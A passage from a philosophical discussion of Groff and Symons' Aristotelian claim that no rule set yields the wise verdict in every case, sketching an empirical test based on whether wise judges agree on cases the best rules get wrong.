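Groff and Symons also claim, on Aristotle's behalf, that no set of if–then rules gives the wise verdict in every situation. A curve could provide evidence about this claim. An investigator could ask several people with a reputation for wisdom to judge new conflicts of value independently, then look at the cases that the best available rules get wrong. If the judges disagreed about those cases as often as chance would predict, the rules would probably have missed only noise. If they agreed more often than that,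 they would be responding to something the rules had left out. It might be a power of the kind Groff and Symons describe, or a pattern that a longer list of rules or a better vocabulary would capture.

Groff and Symons acknowledge that little of their argument will be conclusive for Kantians or utilitarians, who see no theoretical need to distinguish the nice teenager from the wise adult.
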